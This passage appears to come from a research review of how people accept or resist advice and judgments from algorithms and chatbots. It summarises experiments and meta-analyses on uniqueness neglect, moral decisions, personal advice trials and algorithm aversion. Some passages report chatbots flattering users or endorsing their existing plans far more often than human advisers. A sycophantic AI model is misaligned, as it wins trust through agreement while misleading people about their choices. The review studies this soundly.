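A patient who believes this figure can still sensibly choose the doctor. If the patient thinks the chance of being unusual is *p*, the machine's expected accuracy for that patient is 95% − 50% × *p*. This falls below the doctor's 80% when *p* is greater than 0.3, so a patient with an estimate that high should prefer the doctor. If the patient is making a mistake, it is in the estimate of *p*, since only one patient in ten is unusual.

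### Feeling too special to be scored

Some evidence suggests that people overestimate how unusual their values are. In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2023) asked nearly 1,000 people 30 questions about their moral preferences. They sorted each person into one of 16 profiles by whether the person scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants saw a summary of their own profile and an unlabelled bar chart of how common the 16 profiles were, and guessed which bar was theirs. In the first of two studies, 88% chose a bar for a rarer profile than their own. Paying people for correct guesses in the second study did not remove the tendency.

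The 88% figure probably exaggerates the bias. More people have common profiles than rare ones, so random guesses would put most people on a lower bar than their own. Participants who had no idea where they stood would therefore also seem to think they were special.

In a further study with 506 people, participants tended to expect AI to make more mistakes with unusual moral profiles than with typical ones. The more strongly they expected this, the worse they thought it would do with their own profile. In a representative British sample of 446, participants called it unacceptable for AI to score moral traits in 40% of responses and acceptable in 26%. People who expected the scores to be good were more accepting.

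These experiments come closest to testing how people respond to a machine's judgment about their values, but they concern scores that other people might see, for example on a CV or a dating profile. Someone might object to such a score as an invasion of privacy and still want to hear the same judgment in private. The researchers also did not compare AI with a human scorer. People may dislike being scored by anyone, so the results can't show that they objected to the machine in particular.

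### Practical qualities and pleasure

Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, found that people choosing consumer goods favour AI recommenders when practical qualities matter most to them and human recommenders when sensory pleasure does. They call this the "word-of-machine" effect. For example, someone buying a coat for warmth would lean towards a machine's suggestion, but would lean towards a shop assistant's if they were buying it for how it feels on the skin.

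The distinction therefore depends on what the buyer wants, and the same product can fall on either side of it. The researchers found the same pattern whether people had few or many options. *Word of Machine Effect*, an article from Cian's business school, Darden, attributes the pattern to a widespread belief that machines are better at judging practical qualities and worse at judging pleasurable ones, and stresses that this belief may be wrong. Asking people to consider the opposite of their initial belief weakened the effect, which suggests that for many people the belief is only a first impression.

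In one of the experiments, people with practical goals preferred the human when a recommendation had to match their unique preferences, which is consistent with uniqueness neglect. They apparently trusted AI on practical matters in general, but not to know what one particular person needed. On matters of pleasure, people preferred a human to an AI alone, but the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020) reports that a human and an AI recommending together did as well as a human alone.

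These findings suggest that the user with the job offer would readily accept the chatbot's comparison of salaries and pensions, but be more doubtful about its prediction that the work would be stressful. But even practical career advice has to fit the particular person. A pension that suits most employees may not suit someone who plans to emigrate, so the user could end up preferring a human's advice on the whole decision.

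### Moral decisions

People object more strongly when a machine makes a moral decision. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked North Americans to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to decide in several situations where lives or liberty were at stake. Separate groups rated the human and the machine.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
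|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The two surgery results rule out the simple explanation that people object to a machine because they expect it to decide badly. The child recovered in both versions, yet people still found the doctor's decision more acceptable. Another experiment varied the outcome of the drone strike. A good outcome made both deciders more acceptable but did not clearly narrow the gap between them.

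Bigman and Gray attribute the gap to the belief that machines lack a full mind. People judge minds by their *agency*, the ability to think, plan and carry out intentions, and their *experience*, the ability to feel things such as pain, fear or compassion. In the parole study, participants gave the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and the human committee 3.88. For experience, they gave the computer 1.20 and the committee 3.70. These differences statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability in that study and for all of it in some of the others.

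Such an analysis can't prove that beliefs about minds cause the objection, since people who dislike a machine's decision may also rate its mind lower. Direct tests gave mixed results. When Bigman and Gray described a human officer as having less agency or less capacity to feel, people found it less acceptable for him to order a strike, as the explanation predicts. But giving a medical computer an expressive voice and a claim to have emotions did not clearly raise its acceptability (2.43, compared with 2.29 with a flat voice). Ratings of the computer's capacity to feel rose only from 1.14 to 1.95, so few people seem to have believed the claim.

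A better success rate for the computer had a large effect in one version of the surgery experiment and almost none in another. When participants had to choose between a doctor and a computer that were both right 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer. When the computer was right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the computer. In the other version, each participant rated either a doctor or a computer, and read that the average doctor succeeds 75% of the time. Participants rated a computer with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with a 75% rate, and slightly less acceptable than an average doctor.

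The two versions measured different things. Someone can find it inappropriate for a computer to make such a decision and still choose it when a child's life depends on the answer. Seeing the two success rates side by side also makes it hard to ignore that refusing the machine lowers the chance of success. Chatbot users rarely see such a comparison. They receive a single judgment about themselves, with no figure for how often a friend would have been right, so their situation is closer to the version in which the record made no difference.

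People also distinguish between advice and decisions. In a small experiment on the same surgery, 4 of 100 participants wanted the computer to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation. A user who asks a chatbot about a job keeps the final decision, so the objection should be weaker there than in Bigman and Gray's other experiments. Those experiments also concerned strangers in extreme danger, so they do not show how people would react to a decision that affected them personally. The researchers also did not test whether the aversion was specific to moral questions.

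### Which objections better performance could remove

These studies tend to combine objections that call for different answers. A user who is told "you value security more than you admit" might think that machines are bad at judging people, that this machine is describing an average user, or that machines shouldn't make such judgments at all.

Doubts about ability are the easiest to remove. They appear in the belief that algorithms cannot handle intuition, in the preference for human advice about pleasure, and in part of the finding on agency. People should lose these doubts when they see a machine perform well, as they did in the medical experiments. But no one can publish a machine's success rate on claims about values without correct answers to count, so people may keep doubting its ability here even if it improves a great deal.

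People worried about uniqueness neglect need a different kind of evidence, because a higher average success rate does not show whether the machine is right about them in particular. A film service can build up a track record with one viewer, but a chatbot that makes a single claim about a user's values has none. In the medical experiments, merely describing care as personalised removed the resistance, so performance may be irrelevant. A company could describe judgments about values the same way without making them any more accurate.

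People who believe a machine should not answer a certain question should still object however much the machine improves. Friis and Riley tested for this kind of objection in a survey of 2,357 American adults, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants considered a sample of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans. Support for replacing human workers rose from 30% of the occupations to 58%, so much of the resistance depended on performance. For a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people rejected the replacement no matter how good the AI was. Participants only imagined a superior machine, and they may feel differently once they have used one.

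Therapists and clergy often talk with people about what matters in their lives, so this objection may well extend to claims about values. But the survey asked about AI replacing a profession. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that almost all participants (94–96%) approved of AI that supports human workers. A person could reject a machine therapist and still ask a chatbot for an opinion.

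The belief that machines cannot feel is harder to classify. Some people may think a machine without feelings will misjudge what matters to a person, which is a doubt about ability that good judgments could dispel. Others may think only someone who can suffer and care is entitled to make such judgments. A user who thinks this could agree that the chatbot is right about security and still feel it should not have been the one to say so.

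## The view that people readily take machine advice

People who object to machine judgment may still act on it. Someone who thinks only a human can understand relationships may ask a chatbot about a quarrel and then do what it suggests. Some researchers therefore argue that people normally accept a machine's advice and refuse it mainly under special conditions, such as when they have just watched the machine fail or are attached to a judgment of their own.

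The view also explains why so many people expect others to resist machine advice. Logg and colleagues trace the idea that people distrust algorithms to the 1950s, when clinicians reacted with disbelief to Meehl's findings. Those clinicians had just learned that a formula could do part of their job as well as they could, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a patient or a customer would react. Researchers repeated such anecdotes for decades before anyone tested the idea, and some early tests contradicted it. In experiments from the late 1990s, people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human, and they continued to do so after seeing the system make mistakes.

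### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues ran several experiments in which they changed only the label on the advice. In one, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. In another, they predicted where ten songs would rank that week on the Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart.

The researchers then chose matchmaking as the most subjective task they could think of. Participants read a description of a woman named Julia or a man named Mike and saw a photograph of a possible partner. They predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and how funny Julia or Mike would find this person, and how much they would enjoy a dinner date together. In all these tasks, the advice was the average of other people's earlier guesses. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice to either people or an algorithm.

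The table shows the average weight of advice under each label.

| Task | Participants | Human label | Algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight, with a single person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Participants gave the advice more weight in every task when they thought it came from an algorithm. In the first experiment, older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did, but people who were more comfortable with numbers relied on it more.

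These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, many of them reached through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment and decision-making, and asked them to predict what participants had done. Accurate predictions improved a researcher's chance of winning $100. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it less. Graduate students and senior researchers made much the same mistake.

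Participants in these groups saw only one label, and they might have preferred a human if they had thought about the alternative. The researchers therefore let another 52 people choose whose advice about the photograph to see, and 39 (75%) chose the algorithm.

The matchmaking result is good evidence against the idea that people always want a human for questions of love. But none of these experiments gave participants advice about themselves. In the matchmaking experiment, they predicted the taste of Julia, whom they knew only from a short description, so they had little reason to think they understood her better than an algorithm did. Someone told by a machine how much they would enjoy a dinner date has years of evidence about their own taste that the machine lacks.

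Participants may also have taken the word "algorithm" to mean a system with far more data than the 48 people behind the human advice. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants where each kind of advice came from. The human advice was the guess of one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's was based on the guesses of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Although they favored the algorithm, they still gave its advice far too little weight. An average of 314 guesses is so much more reliable than a single guess that they should have adopted it almost completely.

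### When the alternative is one's own judgment

People usually compare advice with their own opinion rather than with a second adviser's. To test whether this matters, Logg and colleagues used a task from Dietvorst and colleagues, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Before seeing any estimates, 403 participants chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. The algorithm was the choice of 88% when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and of 66% when it was their own.

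Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm. The difference arose because participants thought more highly of their own estimates than of a stranger's. A majority still chose the algorithm over themselves, which fits the view that people readily take machine advice. But these participants had no special knowledge of air travel, as people do of their own tastes and values. People could prefer their own judgment much more strongly on those matters, often with good reason.

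Logg and colleagues also compared 301 people recruited online with 70 professionals in US national security, who forecast more often at work. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and then the chances of three events, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so they were less accurate than the online participants when the advice came from an algorithm.

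The two groups also differed in gender (67 of the 70 professionals were men), so experience may not be the whole explanation. If it is, the result may extend to personal advice. A user who has thought about a job offer for weeks may feel like an expert on the decision and discount everyone's opinion, including the chatbot's.

### Following a chatbot's advice about one's own life

The most direct evidence about personal advice is the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

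In eight of the groups, participants discussed a problem of their own. The researchers varied three features of the chatbot, with two versions of each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

- **Safety:** its instructions on safety were either minimal or detailed.
- **Actionability:** it gave either general advice or specific steps.
- **Personalisation:** it either had or lacked the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

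The ninth group, the control, talked with the chatbot about a hobby or interest. All participants knew they were talking to a language model, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported what they had done.

Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Personalisation raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. Neither of the other two features made a clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personal details helped the chatbot give advice that was more practical for each person. They also expect a larger effect from chatbots that remember many conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) studies personalised models over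 a longer period.

People often reported following the advice even when their problems were serious. The researchers assessed severity by combining participants' own ratings with a language model's ratings of the transcripts. People were most likely to report following advice on problems of intermediate severity. Those who rated their problems as very severe were the least likely to do so, but 62% of them still said they had followed the advice.

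A language model also rated the stakes, meaning how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming the advised action was. The share of participants who reported following the advice did not clearly depend on the stakes, and it stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high or very high. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying, because people might be expected to take more care when a mistake would do more harm. That concern is reasonable, but following sensible advice on a serious matter is not a failure of judgment, and the advice was rarely dangerous. Most of the problems were also fairly minor. The researchers reviewed the messages that their safety filter had flagged and judged 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote to be potentially harmful. The filter had already replaced those messages.

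Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to say they had followed the advice. The chatbot's overall sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user, did not predict whether people reported following the advice, although flattery on its own did.

Immediately after the conversation, participants who had discussed a problem and received advice reported slightly lower well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the groups no longer differed. Personalised advice led to slightly higher well-being at that point than advice without personal details, but not to higher well-being than the hobby conversation.

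People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who did not. But the same was true in the hobby group, so the content of the personal advice may not have caused the difference. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial suggests that people accept a chatbot's advice about their lives, but it provides little evidence that doing so serves their interests.

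### How much of the following was due to the chatbot

The hobby group is the hardest part of the trial to interpret. The chatbot made suggestions in roughly four of every ten messages there too, so no group went without advice. The 59.5% who reported following a suggestion may really have done so, since something like trying a new recipe takes little effort. Alternatively, many people may simply say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed advice, in which case the 75.6% figure is also too high. People were 16 percentage points more likely to report following advice after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby, but this gap does not measure how much the advice changed their behaviour.

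Participants also chose their topics and steered the conversations. Somebody who already planned to exercise more could ask about fitness, hear that exercise would help, and then exercise. But people were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which presumably was not what they already had in mind. This suggests that existing plans do not fully explain why people followed the advice, though it is only a correlation because the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was.

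If advice is assigned at random, people's existing plans cannot explain why their choices move toward it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 400 employed adults in South Korea who had workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation written by AI, and could then revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive recommendation put 80% of the money into shares and the conservative one put in 20%, a difference of 60 percentage points, the two groups' final portfolios would differ by about 22 points.

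Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance. This is much less influence than a following rate of 75% might suggest, but it is close to the average weight of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across experiments on advice, so the AI seems to have had about as much influence as advisers usually do. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference, although *Tailored to you* describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice. Choi and colleagues used imaginary money and had no human adviser, so people might respond differently with their own savings or to advice from a person.

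*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial that relates more closely to people's values. Participants spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. One activity was to identify the career goal that best fitted their interests, values and skills. Those who talked with GPT-4o ended the programme less committed to their career plans than those who kept a journal. The conversations evidently affected how people thought about their goals, but this does not show that they accepted a judgment about themselves, because questions alone can make a person doubt a plan.

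### What people say about human and AI advice

The UK trial had no human advisers, so it could not show whether people would have followed a human just as readily. When researchers ask people directly, most say they prefer a human. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked people to rate whose advice they would rather have on ten topics, from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average was 63 overall, 81 for relationships, and 66 for careers and education. Only technology fell below 50.

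The same people might well like a chatbot's advice if they did not know its source. Osborne and Bailey asked 168 others to rate two answers to a question about dating, one from ChatGPT and one from an online worker. They rated ChatGPT's answer as better, more effective and more authentic when they did not know who had written which. In a further study, everyone read ChatGPT's answer, but some believed a person had written it. Those who knew the true source rated the answer lower and recommended it less strongly (5.32 compared with 5.72).

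That difference is fairly small, and it may not affect what people plan to do. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, gave 1,301 Americans advice from ChatGPT on matters such as saving money, quitting smoking and exercising more. Those who knew AI had written it considered the author less competent, but they were no less inclined to follow the advice. However, the topics were practical, and most people already know that smoking is bad for them.

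Professionals' opinions of advice can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others who give advice in their work to rank replies to Reddit users struggling with self-discipline. Without knowing the sources, they ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies. The licensed psychologists and psychotherapists in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* also tended to prefer advice written by AI when they did not know who had written it, but 93.55% of them preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. People may therefore accept good machine advice most readily when they are not thinking about its source, but somebody who has just opened a chatbot can rarely avoid thinking about it.

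### What people do after human and AI advice

Only a few studies compare what people do after advice from a human with what they do after advice from an AI. One of them, *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), studied overweight adults with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is high but not yet in the diabetic range. The researchers referred some to a programme with human coaches and others to a fully automated one, in which an app sent personalised recommendations and reminders (*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*).

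The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that, among 368 participants, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human group had reached a target based on weight, physical activity and blood sugar after a year. The data do not rule out that the AI was up to about 8 percentage points worse. Another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, notes that people were more likely to start and complete the automated programme.

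These outcomes are more convincing than a report of having followed advice, because a person cannot lose weight merely by wanting to please a researcher. Yet EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* describes a follow-up study in which patients continued to value human relationships. The view that people readily take machine advice predicts this combination of stated reservations and ordinary cooperation. Still, the patients had enrolled in a programme to prevent diabetes, so the AI was advising them on how to reach a goal they already had, not telling them what they valued or what goals to pursue.

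An experiment on charitable giving found the opposite combination, with high ratings for the AI but no visible effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would divide the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no adviser.

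| Adviser | Trustworthiness (1–7) | How convincing the advice was | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 5.01 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | 4.35 | 3.45 | £28.30 |
| None | – | – | £30.40 |

Participants rated the AI far more highly than the human advisers, but the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason is that the AI and the humans gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the average was about £37 for the AI and £36 for the humans. The AI also endorsed people's existing plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and this agreement could have earned people's trust without changing their decisions.

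The human advisers were other participants with no particular expertise, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. Only 64% of the people who talked with a human believed they had. The high ratings for the AI therefore do not show that people would trust it more than a friend or a careers adviser.

People who choose to use a chatbot may also respond to it differently from people who would rather not. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. About two thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people did not get the one they wanted.

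On most measures, participants rated the AI above a human partner only if they had asked for an AI. A language model that scored the conversations rated the AI's messages as no more empathetic to these people than to the others, so the difference seems to come from what people expected or wanted. Evidence from people who already go to chatbots for advice may therefore overstate how favorably the rest of the population would respond. This is less of a problem for the UK trial, where everyone talked to GPT-4o, but its participants had still volunteered for an online study.

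Preferences can also change with use. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of the people who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. This effect appeared even among people who had initially wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences moved towards AI only when the conversations were about personal matters. At the start of that study, more participants preferred a human for personal matters, perhaps because the question did not say that the human would be a stranger.

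## The view that the task and the method explain the conflict

Experiments on dating advice have had opposite results. Castelo and colleagues found that people were much less likely to click on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice than on one for a human's. Logg and colleagues found that people predicting a stranger's romantic interest relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. Some researchers argue that such results only seem to conflict, because the experimenters studied different tasks or used different methods. To test this, they pool the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and look for features of the experiments that go with larger or smaller effects.

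Experiments measure acceptance on different scales, so a meta-analysis first converts the results to a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's *d*:

d = (average response to the machine − average response to the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual responses spread around the average. A positive *d* means people responded better to the machine than to the human, and a negative *d* means the opposite.

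The largest recent meta-analysis of consumers found an average *d* of −0.21. If people rate advisers from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the machine's average rating would be about 0.3 points (0.21 × 1.5) below the human's. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than one of the machine about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. An aversion of this size is real but hard to notice in any one person.

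### Capability and the need for personalisation

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, argue that whether people favour a machine or a human depends on the task. In their Capability–Personalization Framework, people favour the machine only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need to fit the decision to the individual. Otherwise they favour the human.

The researchers tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated how capable they thought AI was in each context and how much the task needed personalisation. They rated AI as capable of predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting, and judged that neither task needed personalisation. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films also suit AI's abilities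 but need personalisation. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personalisation, but AI had not yet proved competent at it.

The results fit the framework. People favoured the machine when it seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary (*d* = 0.27). In the other contexts taken together, they favoured the human (*d* = −0.50). The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the results for all four combinations of capability and personalisation in three further analyses. One leaves out eight outliers, one divides high from low ratings at the median, and one drops the studies that scored below the median for quality.

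| Machine's perceived capability | Need for personalisation | *d* without outliers | *d* with a median split | *d* in better studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| High | High | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Low | High | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 | −0.70 | −0.67 |

Only the combination in the top row produced appreciation, however the researchers analysed the data. The need for personalisation made a large difference when the machine seemed capable, lowering *d* from 0.27 to −0.43 in the analysis without outliers, but no clear difference when the machine seemed less capable. This makes sense, because people who expect a machine to do a job badly already have a reason to refuse it.

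The researchers also tested whether other features of the tasks explained the results. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts on how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. No combination that included these ratings identified tasks on which people reliably favoured the machine. But when the machine seemed capable, people showed no sign of aversion to it on emotional tasks (*d* = 0.18, not distinguishable from zero). This counts against the idea that people refuse machines because a question involves feelings. Emotional questions are often also personal, and people may be reacting to that instead.

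The framework predicts averages better than it predicts single experiments. For a new study in the most favourable combination, the researchers' 80% prediction interval ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so even then an experiment could easily show mild aversion. Another weakness is that coders rated the contexts, whereas the framework concerns what participants believed. Some of the studies date from 2000, when participants probably had a lower opinion of machines than a coder would have two decades later.

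Appreciation was also stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body, in countries with low unemployment, when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and when each participant judged only a machine or only a human. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. This does not fit the expectation that people accept machines as they get used to them, but countries differ in many ways, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences.

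The result for attitudes is also surprising. In Qin and colleagues' data, people's stated attitudes toward machines seem to have been more favorable than their behavior. By contrast, the prediabetes patients in the last section had reservations about automated coaching but did as well with it as with a human coach.

### How much of the aversion comes from the research

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela give more weight to research methods. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), they analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average effect size of *d* = −0.21. They argue that consumers' resistance to AI depends strongly on context and is changing quickly.

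Their evidence that aversion has weakened over time is fairly strong. In the published output of their analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, the average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for studies from 2020 onwards. The paper's statement that aversion has nearly disappeared applies only to what the researchers call cognitive responses, such as judgments of competence, where the recent average was 0.02. Emotional (−0.17) and behavioural (−0.19) responses were still negative. People now seem to consider machines about as competent as humans but to remain less willing to use them.

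The studies in this analysis were published between 2002 and 2023, so they contain little about people who use chatbots every day. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's business school, Esade, reports that resistance has fallen, especially since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The data can hardly establish a change since then, because few experiments published by the end of 2023 could have used ChatGPT. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing reluctance, using 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people. That supports the downward trend, although the meta-analyses probably share many experiments.

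Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. They compare studies with and without four realistic features. If they are right, laboratory research overstates the aversion people show in ordinary life.

| Feature of the study | *d* without it | *d* with it |
|---|---|---|
| Took place outside the laboratory or an online survey | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Showed participants more than text | −0.20 | −0.26 |
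| Gave participants a real incentive | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Recorded actual behaviour | −0.23 | −0.14 |

Aversion was smaller in studies that used incentives or measured actual behaviour, but slightly larger in field studies and when participants saw more than text. Chance could easily explain all four differences. Only 21 of the 440 effect sizes came from field settings, so that comparison could have missed a sizable difference. These figures are at most compatible with the claim about realism.

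Other choices by researchers mattered more. The average effect size was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. About 81% of the effect sizes came from comparisons with an expert. Much of what researchers have called aversion to machines may therefore be an ordinary preference for a doctor or a financial adviser over an unfamiliar system.

Participants also responded worse to the machine when they evaluated it alongside a human (−0.38) than when they saw only one of the two (−0.19). Qin and colleagues found the same pattern. This may be because a direct comparison makes people think about what a machine lacks. The effect may depend on what the comparison reveals, since Bigman and Gray's participants chose a medical computer more readily when they could see that it was more accurate than the doctor.

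Many of the experiments told participants little about how well the machine performed. For 275 of the 440 effect sizes, the researchers recorded no information about how the machine's performance compared with the human's. In the rest, the average effect size was −0.53 when the machine was worse, −0.23 when it was equal and −0.11 when it was better, though the last figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A participant who learns nothing about a machine has to guess how good it is, so the experiment partly measures that guess.

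In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) offer preliminary evidence that such guesses change easily. With no information about either adviser, people split about equally between a human and an algorithm. Many more chose the algorithm after reading a very brief account of the data behind it.

The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for other machines, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found by far the most aversion to them (−0.83). That figure comes from only 13 effect sizes, so it may reflect a few unusual experiments. The results of a meta-analysis also depend on which studies researchers include and how they classify them.

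### Hypothetical choices and real judgments

Logg and Schlund proposed a simpler explanation in a 2024 working paper. People asked to imagine choosing between a human and an algorithm often prefer the human, but people making real judgments use the algorithm's advice. Sunstein and Gaffe report that this held across various scenarios, and conclude that researchers need more field studies and fewer hypothetical questions.

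When people are asked whether they would trust an algorithm to choose a romantic partner, they have to imagine the algorithm, and they may picture a crude one. Their answer may also express an opinion about how people ought to find love. Predicting how much Julia will enjoy a date is a concrete problem. The person making the prediction has an uncertain guess and advice that might improve it, and can use the advice without committing to any opinion about machines and love.

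This distinction explains some of the conflict, since many of the findings of aversion come from ratings of imagined advisers, but it can't explain all of it. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments made real forecasts for money, and they still abandoned the model after seeing it err. The people who ignored the advertisement for algorithmic dating advice also made a real, though trivial, choice.

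People show less aversion to algorithms in experiments that describe both advisers more fully. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, ran three experiments on financial and romantic decisions with 841 people in total. Participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that differed in how much control they left to the participant and how much benefit they offered. They found limited evidence that people avoided algorithms by default. Control and benefits both affected participants' choices, and how much each mattered depended on the context.

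The researchers also cite Himmelstein and Budescu, who found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. If the same is true of personal advice, we would learn little about whether people accept a chatbot's claims about their values by asking them in a survey whom they would rather consult.

### Doubts about ability and dislike of machines

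People may refuse a machine because they believe it performs worse than a human, or because they dislike using it even when it performs equally well. Even a realistic experiment may not show which reason applies. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates the two with a model that economists first developed to study discrimination against women.

In the model, an evaluator sees a piece of work, knows whether a human or a machine produced it, and decides whether it is good. The evaluator starts with an expectation about the average ability of humans and of machines, and also has some evidence about this particular piece of work. Aversion is the difference in how favourably the evaluator judges the same work from the two sources:

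aversion = w × (expected human ability − expected machine ability) + (dislike of machines − dislike of humans)

Here *w* is the weight the evaluator gives to prior expectations. It is close to 1 when the evidence about the work is poor, and falls to 0 when the evaluator can see exactly how good the work is.

Suppose someone expects a quality of 7 out of 10 from a human and 5 from a machine, and their dislike of machines adds half a point to their aversion. If they give equal weight to their expectations and the evidence, *w* is 0.5 and their aversion is 0.5 × (7 − 5) + 0.5 = 1.5 points. If they can check the work perfectly, *w* is 0 and only the 0.5 points from dislike remain. A researcher can therefore make the work easier to judge and see how much aversion is left.

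Antoniou tried this with 349 people in the UK, who each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct and earned £0.50 for every judgment they got right. Some participants read that the answers came from human economists, some read that they came from AI chatbots, and some learned nothing about the source. The answers were the same regardless of the stated source. Half of the participants received questions with clear mathematical answers, and the other half received questions that needed more judgment, such as whether limiting rent increases would help more people find a home.

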